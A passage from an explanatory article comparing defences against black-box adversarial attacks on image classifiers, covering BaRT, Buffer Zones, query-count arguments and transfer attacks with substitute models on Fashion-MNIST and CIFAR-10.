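BaRT did better on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. With six transforms, it raised accuracy under the strongest attacker from 11.1% to 41.7% but lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. A defence that combined random resizing and padding with an extra trained classifier gave no improvement on either dataset.

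Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 points on each dataset. The best, Buffer Zones, gives several networks differently transformed copies of the image, keeps the transformations secret and rejects the image unless all the networks agree. It does not use randomness. On CIFAR-10 it stopped 92.6% of the attacks, but clean accuracy fell by 17 points.

### Do query counts matter?

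Byun and colleagues argue that a defence can be useful even if it only raises the number of queries an attack needs. Queries take time and may cost money, and thousands of nearly identical images can alert the people running the service. Other researchers have proposed storing past queries to detect such patterns. A defence that raises the number of queries needed from a few thousand to several hundred thousand could therefore make an attack impractical, even though adversarial examples still exist.

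Transfer attacks largely avoid this problem. The adaptive attacker in *Beware the Black-Box* makes many queries to train a substitute model, but can then use it to attack any number of images without further queries. The queries include at most eight versions of each training image, so they should also be harder to detect than thousands of variations on one picture.

Qin and colleagues left transfer attacks out of their study, arguing that attackers can rarely obtain the training data. The results with substitute models partly support this argument, since even the undefended network kept 79.3% accuracy against an attacker with 1% of the data. But attackers can use public models instead of training their own, and the smoothed attack by Dong and colleagues fooled eight defences most of the time without querying them.

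An attacker can also combine the two approaches by using a substitute model's gradients to choose which directions to query. Byun and colleagues found that noise alone could not effectively stop such an attack. Adding adversarial training to the noise lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4% at 20,000 queries.
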